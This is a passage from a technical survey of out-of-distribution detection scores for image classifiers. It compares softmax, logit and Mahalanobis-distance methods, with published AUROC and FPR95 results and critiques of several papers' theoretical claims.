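MSP ignores how the remaining probability is distributed. If the top class has 0.5, a single rival might hold the other half, or 999 classes might share it. The Shannon entropy,

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

is 0.69 in the first case and 4.15 in the second. Using $-H(p)$ as the score therefore treats an image with two plausible labels as more in-distribution than one with hundreds. Hendrycks and Gimpel had already tried the divergence of $p$ from the uniform distribution, which equals $\log C - H(p)$ and so ranks images in the same way. On their tasks, its results closely tracked those of MSP.

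Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*, replaced Shannon entropy with a generalized entropy over the $M$ most probable classes. With the probabilities sorted so that $p_{(1)}$ is the largest, the score is

$$s_{\text{GEN}} = -\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{(m)}^{\gamma}\,\big(1 - p_{(m)}\big)^{\gamma}, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1$$

"GEN: Pushing the Limits of Softmax-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection" uses $\gamma = 0.1$ and $M = 100$ on ImageNet. Each term in the sum is zero at a probability of 0 or 1 and rises steeply from both ends. A probability of 0.00001 adds 0.32, and a probability of 0.5 adds 0.87. In Shannon entropy, the same two probabilities contribute 0.0001 and 0.35.

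Liu and colleagues motivate GEN by this sensitivity to small deviations from a fully confident prediction. But sensitivity alone can't improve AUROC, which depends only on how the score ranks images. With two classes, MSP, entropy and GEN all rank images identically, because each score depends only on the larger probability and rises with it. With more classes, a small $\gamma$ changes the ranking by giving the less likely classes more weight.

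This is also why GEN needs $M$. If the top class has probability 0.99 and the other 999 classes share the rest equally, the top class adds 0.63 to the untruncated sum and the others add 316 in total, so random variation in tiny probabilities would dominate the score.

GEN is closely related to ODIN when $\gamma$ is small, although this isn't obvious from its formula. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, each term approaches $1 + \gamma \log[p(1-p)]$. Since $\log p_c$ is a logit minus the log-sum-exp, the score then mostly measures how far the log-sum-exp lies above the mean of the $M$ largest logits. For a confident prediction, the log-sum-exp is close to the largest logit, so GEN is roughly ODIN's large-temperature score restricted to the top $M$ classes. This approximation is loose at $\gamma = 0.1$.

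### KL matching

MSP, entropy and GEN don't depend on which classes receive the probability, only on the sizes of the probabilities. KL matching, from Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, uses the identities of the classes too. For each class $k$, it averages the probability vectors of all calibration images that the classifier assigns to $k$. This average, $d_k$, is a template of how predictions for that class usually look. The score is the negative Kullback–Leibler divergence from the closest template:

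$$s_{\text{KL}} = -\min_k \sum_c p_c \log \frac{p_c}{d_{k,c}}$$

The calibration images need no labels, since the classifier's own predictions sort them into groups.

KL matching can detect an unusual split of probability between classes that the largest probability and the entropy both miss. For example, a classifier might have three classes, two similar dog breeds and a truck, with a template of (0.60, 0.35, 0.05) for the first breed. An image with exactly those probabilities has a divergence of 0 from the template, although its largest probability is only 0.60. An image with (0.60, 0.05, 0.35), where the probability is split mainly between a dog breed and the truck, has the same largest probability and entropy, but its divergence from that template is 0.58.

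The templates form a $C$-by-$C$ table. *Predicted Embedding Power Regression for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) notes that the amount of computation therefore grows with the square of the number of classes and becomes prohibitive for tens of thousands of classes. It should be small for ImageNet, because comparing $p$ with all the templates takes about a million multiplications, half as many as the last layer of ResNet-50. *MOS* (2021) reports that its own method is six times as fast as KL matching, but the difference may be due more to the implementation than to the arithmetic.

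### Results on six ImageNet networks

The supplement to *GEN* compares these scores on six classifiers. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over OpenImage-O, Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-O. It also includes the largest logit for comparison. BiT, RepVGG and ResNet-50-D are convolutional networks, and DeiT, Swin and ViT-B/16 are transformers.

| Score | BiT | RepVGG | ResNet-50-D | DeiT | Swin | ViT-B/16 | Mean |
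|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 77.0 | 78.0 | 78.0 | 79.4 | 87.6 | 89.3 | 81.6 |
| ODIN | 79.2 | 77.7 | 75.3 | 77.1 | 88.0 | 94.6 | 82.0 |
| Largest logit | 78.4 | 77.5 | 75.5 | 76.8 | 88.4 | 94.6 | 81.9 |
| Entropy | 78.6 | 79.0 | 78.8 | 80.6 | 89.6 | 91.9 | 83.1 |
| KL matching | 83.4 | 81.3 | 82.7 | 83.5 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 85.1 |
| GEN | 80.0 | 81.3 | 82.8 | 84.6 | 91.5 | 94.3 | 85.7 |

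ODIN and the largest logit never differ by more than 0.8 points, while both differ from MSP by up to 5 points. The large-temperature limit explains this if the mean logit varies little between images and the pixel shift has little effect. The evidence is imperfect because Liu and colleagues copied the ODIN results from Wang and colleagues, who did not publish their $T$ and $\varepsilon$. However, the supplement also tests MSP at several temperatures without the pixel shift, and on Swin its AUROC at $T = 5$ was 88.0%, the same as ODIN's.

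A high temperature doesn't always improve detection. On DeiT and ResNet-50-D, ODIN did more than 2 points worse than MSP, probably because the high-temperature limit gives all 1,000 classes equal weight, including hundreds with very low logits. When Liu and colleagues varied the number of top classes used in GEN and in the energy score, including more classes made detection worse on most networks, with ViT-B/16 as the exception. ODIN's largest improvement over MSP was also on ViT-B/16.

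GEN beats MSP by an average of 4.2 points on these four test sets. Liu and colleagues also tested it on two collections of scene photographs, SUN and Places, with the same $\gamma$ and $M$. Its lead there was only 0.8 points, so part of the larger gain may depend on the choice of test sets.

### Saturation and rounding

A confident network gives many images, both ID and OOD, a probability very close to 1. This does no harm if the scores keep their order, but rounding can make different scores equal, and an OOD image whose score rounds to 1 passes every possible threshold. This is much more likely in the 16-bit formats that many networks now use than in single precision. With only one competing class, the largest probability rounds to exactly 1 once the gap between the two largest logits reaches about 8.3 in float16 or 6.2 in bfloat16.

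Anyone who has the logits can avoid this by computing the log-odds of the predicted class directly:

$$\log\frac{p_{\max}}{1 - p_{\max}} = l_{\max} - \log\sum_{k \ne \hat y} e^{l_k}$$

Here $\hat y$ is the predicted class. The log-odds rank images exactly as MSP does but don't saturate. A user who receives only rounded probabilities can't recover the order lost to rounding.

### Confidence far from the training data

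Higher precision doesn't help if the network is confident about out-of-distribution images. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a large family of networks is highly confident far from the training data along almost every direction in input space.

The proof applies to networks whose activation function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, or its "leaky" variant, which shrinks them. The other layers can be fully connected, convolutional, residual or pooling layers. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region the logits are an affine function of the input, $l = Vx + a$.

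Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing factor $\alpha$. The regions are convex and there are finitely many, so from some $\alpha$ onward the input stays in one region. Let $v_k$ be the row of $V$ for class $k$ in that region, and $k^*$ the class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$. Then

$$p_{k^*}(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \ne k^*} e^{\alpha (v_k - v_{k^*})\cdot x + a_k - a_{k^*}}}$$

Every $(v_k - v_{k^*})\cdot x$ is negative unless two classes tie, so every exponential goes to zero and the probability goes to 1. The theorem requires that no two rows of $V$ are identical in any region, so exact ties are possible only on a set of measure zero and the result holds for almost every $x$. Dividing the exponents by a temperature $T$ doesn't prevent this, because they still go to minus infinity. The largest logit also grows without limit along the ray whenever $v_{k^*}\cdot x$ is positive,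 so logit scores can fail in the same way.

Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. Hein and colleagues therefore multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until the classifier gave one class a probability of 99.9%. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the median factor was only 8.1. When they clipped the scaled images back to the valid pixel range, the network still gave one class a probability above 95% on 99.9% of them.

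They also searched near noise images for images that the network classified confidently. For CIFAR-10, the resulting images had an average probability of 1.000 and the AUROC was 3.5%, far below chance. These images are worst cases, and the same network's AUROC was 85.0% when the OOD set was ordinary photographs of house numbers.

The theorem doesn't cover standard vision transformers. ViT-B/16, for example, uses a smooth activation function and normalises the feature vector just before the linear layer. This normalisation bounds the logits, so the largest probability stays below some fixed value, though that value can be very close to 1.

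### Ambiguous images

Probability scores also wrongly reject some ID images. ImageNet has many classes that look alike, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a classifier may spread its probability over several of them when an image's exact class is hard to determine. They proposed the largest logit as a score partly for this reason, and it does better than MSP in their tests with many classes. Images that show several objects can cause the same spread.

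A better classifier would not remove the problem. If a photograph could equally well show either of two breeds, the correct probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5. MSP then gives it the same score as S in the worked example, which lies halfway between the two classes and far from both. KL matching helps if the confusion is common enough to appear in a template. Entropy and GEN help a little, because they distinguish probability split between two classes from probability spread over hundreds.

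### Limited access and misclassifications

MSP, entropy and GEN need only the classifier's output, which is their main practical advantage. Liu and colleagues designed GEN for commercial classifiers whose users can see the probabilities but not the features or training data. ODIN also needs gradients with respect to the pixels, and KL matching also needs a set of ID images.

Probability scores were also the best at detecting ordinary misclassifications in both convolutional networks and a vision transformer, as Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026) found in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. Hendrycks and Gimpel had already used MSP to separate correct predictions from errors, with AUROCs of 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100. ODIN's score also helps identify errors. When Liang and colleagues set a threshold that accepted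 80% of CIFAR-10 test images, their DenseNet correctly classified up to 98.5% of the accepted images and about 82% of the rejected ones.

MSP does well at misclassification detection because it estimates the chance that the predicted label is right, and a good score ranks images by that chance. Every test image in this task belongs to a known class, so if the classifier's probabilities are accurate, the chance is $\max_c p_c$ and MSP is the best possible score. This holds even if the probabilities are inaccurate, as long as MSP still ranks the images in the right order.

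OOD detection requires a different quantity, the likelihood ratio between the ID and OOD distributions. The softmax probabilities estimate how likely each class is *given that* the image belongs to one of them, so even perfectly accurate probabilities may not show whether it does. A photograph that could show either of two known breeds has a 50% chance of a wrong label, so a misclassification detector should reject it and an OOD detector should accept it. Conversely, inputs Q and R in the worked example lie far from the training features, but their probabilities are identical to those of a typical training image.

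## Scores from logits

The two standard logit scores are the largest logit and the log-sum-exp of the logits. Both depend on the offset shared by all the logits, which softmax removes. They also treat ambiguous images differently from MSP, which can matter even on a network whose offset hardly varies.

### The largest logit

The simplest logit score is the logit of the predicted class:

$$s_{\text{ML}} = \max_c l_c$$

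Hendrycks and colleagues proposed the maximum logit as a score for classifiers with hundreds of classes, many of which look alike. Suppose a classifier has 1,000 classes and gives most of them a logit of 0. One photograph clearly shows a dog breed, which gets a logit of 12. Another fits five breeds equally well, and each gets 12. An OOD image weakly matches one class, which gets 8.

| Image | Largest probability | Largest logit | Log-sum-exp |
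|---|---|---|---|
| Dog of one clear breed | 0.994 | 12 | 12.01 |
| Dog that fits five breeds | 0.200 | 12 | 13.61 |
| OOD image | 0.749 | 8 | 8.29 |

MSP ranks the OOD image above the ambiguous dog because softmax splits the dog's probability among five breeds. Each extra breed adds a term to the softmax denominator but leaves the largest logit at 12, so the maximum logit score ranks both dogs above the OOD image.

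The same property can make detection worse on near-OOD images. A dog of a breed outside the 1,000 classes may also match several known breeds strongly, and this ambiguity doesn't lower the largest logit as it would the largest softmax probability.

The original results are consistent with this. For a ResNet-50 trained on the 365 scene classes of Places365, switching from MSP to the largest logit raised the AUROC from 72% to 98% on computer-generated blobs and from 65% to 79% on textures, but only from 61% to 64% on scene classes missing from the training data. For an ImageNet classifier, the AUROC rose by 2 to 7 points on photographs but fell from 89% to 79% on one type of random noise. For CIFAR-10, which has ten fairly distinct classes, the average AUROC rose by only 0.1 points, which may be why earlier work on small datasets overlooked the largest logit as a score.

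Hendrycks and colleagues also tested multi-label classifiers, which use a separate sigmoid for each class instead of a softmax, so a person, a dog and a bicycle in one photograph can all have probabilities near 1. The largest logit had an AUROC of 90.9% with PASCAL VOC as ID data and 90.3% with MS-COCO. Applying softmax to the same MS-COCO logits and using MSP lowered the AUROC by 19.6 points. A sigmoid loss depends on the value of each logit, not just the differences between logits, so training does determine their common offset.

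### Energy

The energy score uses all the logits:

$$s_{\text{E}} = \log \sum_c e^{l_c}$$

The name comes from physics, where energy is the negative of this quantity and is lower for more probable states. The energy score exceeds the largest logit by $-\log \max_c p_c$, which is between 0 and $\log C$. The two scores are therefore almost equal for confident predictions, and with 1,000 classes they never differ by more than 6.9. Ambiguity raises the energy score, as the second dog in the table shows.

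Liu and colleagues proposed energy for OOD detection in 2020 and compared it with MSP on WideResNets, averaging the results over six OOD sets. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, energy reduced FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0% but raised AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%. With CIFAR-100, it reduced FPR95 from 80.4% to 73.6% and raised AUROC from 75.5% to 79.6%.

On two of the OOD sets for CIFAR-10, switching from MSP to energy improved FPR95 but worsened AUROC. For house numbers, FPR95 fell from 48.5% to 35.6% and AUROC from 91.9% to 91.0%. For textures, FPR95 fell by 6.5 points and AUROC by 3.3. This is probably because energy raises the scores of ambiguous ID images, which are among the lowest under MSP and so largely determine its FPR95, but orders many other pairs of images less well.

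Energy can have a temperature too:

$$T \log \sum_c e^{l_c/T} \approx T\log C + \bar l + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(l)}{2T}$$

The approximation holds for large $T$, and $\operatorname{Var}(l)$ is the variance of an image's logits across classes. At very low temperatures the energy score approaches the largest logit, and at high temperatures it approaches the mean logit plus a constant. This helps explain why Liu and colleagues found that raising $T$ toward 1,000 made the energy score worse. The same change often improves MSP, which at high temperatures depends on the largest logit minus the mean.

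### Does energy measure the density of the inputs?

The main theoretical argument for energy is that it tracks the probability density of the inputs. One can treat the logits as defining a joint density over images $x$ and classes $c$:

$$p(x,c) = \frac{e^{l_c(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \int \sum_k e^{l_k(x)}\,dx$$

Dividing by the sum over classes gives the usual softmax probabilities, so this model agrees with the classifier. Summing over classes gives the density of the image:

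$$\log p(x) = \log \sum_k e^{l_k(x)} - \log Z$$

$Z$ is the same for every image, so energy ranks images by $p(x)$. Liu and colleagues concluded in the conference version of their paper that energy is "linearly aligned with the log likelihood function".

The equation is correct for the density that the logits define, but that density need not match the distribution of the training images. Any function of $x$ can be turned into a log density this way if the integral is finite.

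Training with cross-entropy doesn't guarantee that energy matches the density of the training images either, because adding the same number to all of an image's logits doesn't change the loss. For any density $q$, adding $\log q(x) - \log\sum_k e^{l_k(x)}$ to every logit of each image $x$ makes energy exactly $\log q(x)$. This $q$ could be the true density of the training images, or one that is highest on OOD images.

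In practice the architecture and optimiser determine which of these equivalent solutions a network reaches, and with SGD and weight decay the offset can almost disappear. Begon and Geurts, in *Sample-free white-box out-of-distribution detection for deep learning*, measured the mean row of the last layer in six kinds of CIFAR network. Its length was at most about 0.000005, while the average logit of the predicted class was between 10 and 14. The mean logit was therefore practically constant, so energy on these networks adds no information about $p(x)$ to the class probabilities.

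A later version of the energy paper drops the equation for $\log p(x)$ and argues from the training loss instead. Training raises the true class's logit, which usually dominates the log-sum-exp, so Liu and colleagues conclude that it raises the energy score of ID images overall. This isn't true of every step. If we take a small gradient step of size $\eta$ directly on the logits of one image, the log-sum-exp changes by about

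$$\eta\Big(p_y - \sum_c p_c^2\Big)$$

With two classes and a true-class probability of 0.9, the bracket is 0.08 and the score rises. With a true-class probability of 0.1, it is −0.72 and the score falls. The argument therefore holds for images that the network already classifies fairly confidently. It does not directly cover OOD images, whose scores may rise as well.

Experiments give another reason to doubt the density explanation. The Joint Energy-based Model (JEM) is a classifier whose training also fits the log-sum-exp to the density of the images. Liu and colleagues compared it with an ordinary classifier, using CIFAR-10 as ID data and house numbers as OOD data. JEM's density had an AUROC of 67%, while the ordinary classifier's energy had 91%, although JEM's training should have helped if energy worked by tracking density. JEM's own MSP had 89%, so a worse network doesn't fully explain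 the difference. One reviewer of the paper pointed out that JEM's log density is energy, apart from a constant, and asked why the results were so different. Another argued that the density claim requires logits that are already normalised.

Liu and colleagues trained the offset by fine-tuning their classifiers with an additional loss. The loss penalizes ID images whose energy score is too low and images from a large outlier set whose score is too high. On CIFAR-10, this reduced FPR95 from 33.0% to 3.3%. An older method that trains the softmax probabilities to be uniform on the same outliers reached 8.5%, so most of the improvement probably came from training on outliers rather than from this particular loss.

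### Feature norm and angle

We can write the logit of class $c$ as

$$l_c = \|w_c\|\,\|h\|\cos\theta_c + b_c$$

where $\theta_c$ is the angle between the feature vector and the row of $W$ for that class. Begon and Geurts report that the row lengths and biases vary little between classes on balanced datasets. The largest logit therefore mostly combines a class-agnostic quantity, the feature norm $\|h\|$, with the angle to the predicted class.

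Softmax probabilities depend on the feature norm. If there is no bias, doubling $h$ doubles every gap between logits, which changes the probabilities exactly as halving the temperature would. Larger gaps also reduce the loss on correctly classified images, so training encourages longer features for them. An OOD image with few of the patterns the encoder has learned to detect may activate its features only weakly and so have a smaller norm.

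Ding, Liu and colleagues saw this in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025), where they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with only two features so that they could plot them. The features of house-number images clustered near the origin. But two features are far fewer than usual, and the pattern doesn't hold on every network. Begon and Geurts tested the norm and the angle as separate scores. The table gives their AUROCs in percent, averaged over three training runs, with CIFAR-10 as ID data. Tiny ImageNet contains small photographs of objects. The "product" columns use $w_c \cdot h$ for the predicted class, which is the largest logit without its bias.

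| Network | House numbers: norm | Angle | Product | Tiny ImageNet: norm | Angle | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 85.5 | 93.4 | 93.3 | 80.2 | 88.4 | 88.8 |
| WideResNet | 92.2 | 92.6 | 95.4 | 76.4 | 88.7 | 87.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | 65.2 | 96.5 | 93.9 | 46.8 | 89.7 | 83.6 |

On the WideResNet, images of house numbers had smaller norms than most CIFAR-10 images, and the product of the norm and the angle beat either one alone. On the DenseNet, the norm was slightly worse than chance for Tiny ImageNet, and the product did 6 points worse than the angle alone. The norm's performance can also vary a lot between training runs of the same architecture. With random noise as the OOD data, the ResNet-50's norm had an average AUROC of 54% with a standard deviation of 33 points, while the angle averaged 92% with a standard deviation of 3 points.

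Decoupled maximum logit, a 2023 score included in a comparison in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, adds the two factors instead of multiplying them:

$$s_{\text{DML}} = \lambda \max_c \cos\theta_c + \|h\|$$

A larger $\lambda$ reduces the influence of the norm, which would help on a network like the DenseNet. But the right value depends on how informative the norm is, and we can't determine that from ID images alone.

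### LogitGap

LogitGap also comes from *Revisiting Logit Distributions*. Its basic form, the largest logit minus the average of all the others, ranks images in the same way as ODIN's large-temperature limit. The full method uses only the $N$ largest logits. With the logits sorted so that $l_{(1)}$ is the largest, the score is

$$s_{\text{LG}} = l_{(1)} - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=2}^{N} l_{(j)} = \log p_{(1)} - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=2}^{N} \log p_{(j)}$$

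As in the basic form, a common offset cancels, so LogitGap is a probability score for any $N$. The LogitGap paper presents it as a way to keep the magnitudes that softmax discards. The paper illustrates the problem with two logit vectors, (0.56, −0.98, −0.98) and (0.98, −0.63, −0.50), that both have a largest probability of 0.70. These vectors differ mostly by a common offset, so LogitGap barely separates them either, with scores of 1.540 and 1.543.

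Restricting the sum to the top $N$ classes reduces the influence of hundreds of irrelevant ones. The default is 20% of the classes for large datasets and 50% for small ones. An alternative procedure chooses $N$ without real OOD images:

1. Compute the features of 100 ID images.
2. Mix pairs of features from different classes, with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, and add random noise on large datasets. The results serve as synthetic OOD features.
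3. Compute the logits of both groups, and choose the $N$ for which the average of the second- to $N$-th-largest logits is most different between them, with the synthetic group higher.

For ImageNet, this procedure chose $N = 88$. Using real OOD images gave values between 90 and 110 and almost identical results.

The paper also states a theorem that LogitGap's FPR is no higher than MSP's when the softmax temperature exceeds $2(C-1)$, but the proof doesn't establish it. For logits between −1 and 1, the proof requires the LogitGap threshold divided by $2(C-1)$ to be at least as large as the MSP threshold. This condition can't hold, because the scaled LogitGap threshold is at most $1/C$, while any MSP threshold that rejects an image must be above $1/C$. Also, MSP at a very high temperature ranks images in nearly the same order as LogitGap with all the classes, so neither can perform much better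 than the other.

The experimental evidence is better. The table gives average AUROCs in percent for three classifiers trained with cross-entropy and for CLIP. CLIP compares an image with written class names and uses the scaled cosine similarities as logits. The OOD sets differ between columns.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, CLIP ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
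| MSP | 89.8 | 78.6 | 84.6 | 77.1 |
| Largest logit | 89.9 | 80.1 | 84.3 | 77.0 |
| Energy | 90.0 | – | 84.0 | 74.8 |
| LogitGap | 90.6 | 80.3 | 84.7 | 79.2 |

On the three ordinary classifiers, LogitGap beats the best of the other scores by 0.03 to 0.6 points. (The paper describes the CIFAR networks as ResNet-50s, but Ding and colleagues list the same MSP results on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18, so they are probably ResNet-18s.) Energy and the largest logit, which did well in their original experiments, clearly beat MSP here only on CIFAR-100.

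The larger gain on CLIP shows that a common offset can be harmful. With Textures as the OOD set, the largest logit averaged 30.8 for ImageNet photographs and 28.7 for OOD images, but the other logits averaged 17.3 and 18.9. OOD images therefore matched class names somewhat better overall. This raises their largest logit and their energy, so those two scores had AUROCs of only 71.9% and 66.1%. LogitGap subtracts most of the shared increase and reached an AUROC of 85.7%, about the same as MSP's 85.8%.

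### Different features with the same energy

FEVER-OOD, the method of Isaac-Medina and colleagues, tries to reduce the blind spots in the energy score that come from the last layer. It inserts a narrower linear layer before the classifier to shrink the null space. It also tries to enlarge the last layer's smallest singular value, $\sigma_{\min}$, by adding a penalty proportional to $1/\sigma_{\min}$ to the training loss.

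They tested both changes on methods that already train with synthetic outliers, including VOS, which draws outliers from low-density regions of the feature space, and Dream-OOD, which generates outlier images with a diffusion model.

| Method and ID data | Change | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOS, CIFAR-10 | None (128 features) | 33.7% | 92.2% |
| | Penalty only | 33.2% | 92.9% |
| | 96 features and penalty | 28.2% | 94.8% |
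| | 10 features | 37.6% | 92.7% |
| Dream-OOD, CIFAR-100 | None (512 features) | 51.0% | 88.1% |
| | 100 features | 42.8% | 90.0% |
| Dream-OOD, ImageNet-100 | None (512 features) | 39.3% | 91.8% |
| | Penalty only | 65.3% | 86.9% |
| | 100 features and penalty | 36.5% | 92.7% |

The best CIFAR-10 result came from a last layer whose null space still had at least 86 dimensions. Reducing the number of features to 10 can eliminate this null space, but it made FPR95 worse than the baseline and lowered classification accuracy from 94.8% to 92.0%. On ImageNet-100, using the penalty alone made results much worse. Isaac-Medina and colleagues suggest that it disrupted the pretrained last layer.

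The linearity of the inserted layer is also a more basic reason to doubt that a smaller null space explains the gains. Together with the classifier, the layer still forms a single linear map from the encoder's 128 features to 10 logits, and that map has a null space of at least 118 dimensions however wide the layer is. Narrowing the last layer's input only moves part of the information loss one layer earlier. Images with different encoder features can therefore still have the same energy, and the improvement must come from what the network learns with the extra layer. For VOS, one possibility is that outliers drawn in a smaller feature space differ from ID features more often in directions that affect energy.

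### Training with normalized logits

With ordinary cross-entropy, a network can keep reducing the loss on a correctly classified image by making its logits longer, even if their direction doesn't change. LogitNorm prevents this by dividing the logits by their norm during training:

$$-\log \frac{e^{l_y/(\tau\|l\|)}}{\sum_k e^{l_k/(\tau\|l\|)}}$$

Here $\tau$ is a fixed temperature. The network can reduce this loss only by changing the direction of the logits. Unlike cross-entropy, the loss also depends on the common offset. For given gaps between logits, the norm is smallest when the mean logit is zero, which makes the normalized gaps as large as possible. LogitNorm therefore pushes the mean logit toward zero on correctly classified images.

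Ding and colleagues found that LogitNorm concentrates the features in a few directions and tends to make them collapse toward the origin. They argue that the logit norm is roughly proportional to the feature norm, so LogitNorm in effect scales each image by its features' distance from the origin. The proportionality held in their measurements, but it isn't guaranteed when there are more features than classes, because a feature vector in the null space can be long yet add nothing to the logits.

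Their extension, ELogitNorm, divides the logits by the average distance from the feature vector to the boundaries between the predicted class $\hat y$ and the others:

$$D(h) = \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{i \ne \hat y} \frac{l_{\hat y} - l_i}{\|w_{\hat y} - w_i\|}$$

If the denominators are all similar, this is proportional to LogitGap with $N = C$. A common offset cancels in both $D(h)$ and the softmax, so this loss, like cross-entropy, does not determine the offset.

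The next table shows AUROCs in percent for MSP after training with each loss. The CIFAR networks are ResNet-18s. For ImageNet, Ding and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for 30 epochs.

| Training loss | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet near | ImageNet far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 88.0 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 77.8 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| LogitNorm | 92.3 | 96.7 | 78.5 | 81.5 | 74.6 | 91.5 |
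| ELogitNorm | 92.9 | 96.7 | 79.7 | 84.5 | 76.9 | 93.2 |

Both losses help much more on far-OOD than on near-OOD images, and on CIFAR-100 both make near-OOD detection slightly worse. Changing the loss improves far-OOD detection by much more than the differences between MSP, energy and LogitGap on the ordinary classifiers above. Both losses require retraining the classifier. After 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 95.1% with cross-entropy, 94.3% with LogitNorm and 94.5% with ELogitNorm, although ELogitNorm had caught up after 200 epochs.

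ELogitNorm's softmax probabilities also need rescaling before they can be read as confidence. Without rescaling, they differed from the actual accuracy by an average of 26.7 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for cross-entropy. Dividing the logits by $D(h)$ at test time, as in training, reduced the difference to 1.8 points.

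## Distances to the training features

A distance score compares an input's feature vector with the features of ID training images, so it can respond to differences that the last layer removes. It requires calibration data and a definition of distance.

### The Mahalanobis score

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known distance score in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. In its basic form it has three steps:

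1. Compute the features of the $N$ training images, and average them within each class $c$ to get a class mean $\mu_c$.
2. Subtract from each feature the mean of its own class, and compute one covariance matrix from all the differences:
$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} (h_i-\mu_c)(h_i-\mu_c)^\top$$
3. For a test image, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to every class mean. The score is the negative of the smallest one:
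$$s_{\text{Maha}} = -\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)$$

If the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with its own mean and a shared covariance, the score ranks images by their log density under the closest class. Lee and colleagues chose this model because of its link to the softmax. Expanding the squared distance to class $c$ gives

$$h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h - 2\Big(\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}h - \tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c\Big)$$

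When all classes are equally common, the expression in brackets is the logit of class $c$ in a softmax classifier with weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$. The term $h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h$ is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax but remains in the distance.

Gaussian features with a shared covariance lead to a softmax classifier, but a softmax classifier's features can have almost any distribution. Lee and colleagues found that assigning images to the nearest class mean was about as accurate as the softmax on three datasets. This shows that the class means are well separated, which doesn't require Gaussian features.

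### Several layers or one

The original method also shifted the pixels to raise the score, as ODIN does, and added up distances from several layers of the network. The table shows the effect of each change for a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with images of house numbers as OOD data.

| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 67.5% | 89.9% |
| ODIN | 13.5% | 96.7% |
| Mahalanobis, last feature | 45.5% | 93.9% |
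| With pixel shift | 7.7% | 98.3% |
| With several layers | 8.6% | 98.4% |
| With both | 3.6% | 99.1% |

Earlier layers retain details of an image's appearance that the last feature may lack, and distances measured in those layers worked better for some OOD sets. But the layers need weights, which Lee and colleagues fitted with a logistic regression on 1,000 ID images and 1,000 images from the same OOD set they tested on.

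They also tried fitting the weights without OOD images, using adversarially altered ID images instead. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, this lowered the AUROC on LSUN scene photographs from 98.2% to 82.3%. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) dropped the combination of layers because it requires explicit OOD data. Müller and Hein (2025) note in *Mahalanobis++* that the field has since moved to using only the last feature.

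### What dividing by the covariance does

The eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ are perpendicular feature directions, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the centred training features in that direction. If $t_j$ is the test feature's displacement from a class mean along direction $j$, its squared distance is

$$\sum_j \frac{t_j^2}{\lambda_j}$$

A displacement of 1 adds 0.25 to the sum if the variance is 4, but 100 if the variance is 0.01. The Mahalanobis distance therefore magnifies deviations in directions where training features hardly vary.

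Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) tested how much these directions matter in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*. They sorted the principal directions of the 512 features of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 by variance. A classifier that used only the first nine directions was 94.1% accurate, while one that used only the other 503 was 20.5% accurate. But for detecting house numbers, the distance computed from those 503 directions alone had an AUROC of 93.9%, the same as the full distance.

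Fitting a single Gaussian to all the training data, without class labels, also gave 93.9%. The Mahalanobis score's success on this task therefore has little to do with classification, even though Lee and colleagues derived it from a classifier. Residual scores, the subject of the next section, keep only the directions outside the principal ones.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

The same directions can make near-OOD detection worse. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as OOD data. The OOD images lay farther from the class means than ID images in the 120 directions with the highest variance, but about equally far in the rest. The remaining directions contributed much of the total distance, so their random variation hid the difference, and the AUROC was only 75%.

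Their remedy is to fit a second Gaussian to all the training features without using labels. If $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ are its mean and covariance, the score is

$$s_{\text{rel}} = -\min_c\Big[(h-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c) - (h-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(h-\mu_0)\Big]$$

Apart from a constant and a factor of two, this is the log-likelihood ratio between the closest class and the training data as a whole. The second Gaussian replaces the OOD distribution in the optimal score discussed earlier. That is a reasonable assumption for near-OOD images, which share the general characteristics of the training data but belong to none of its classes.

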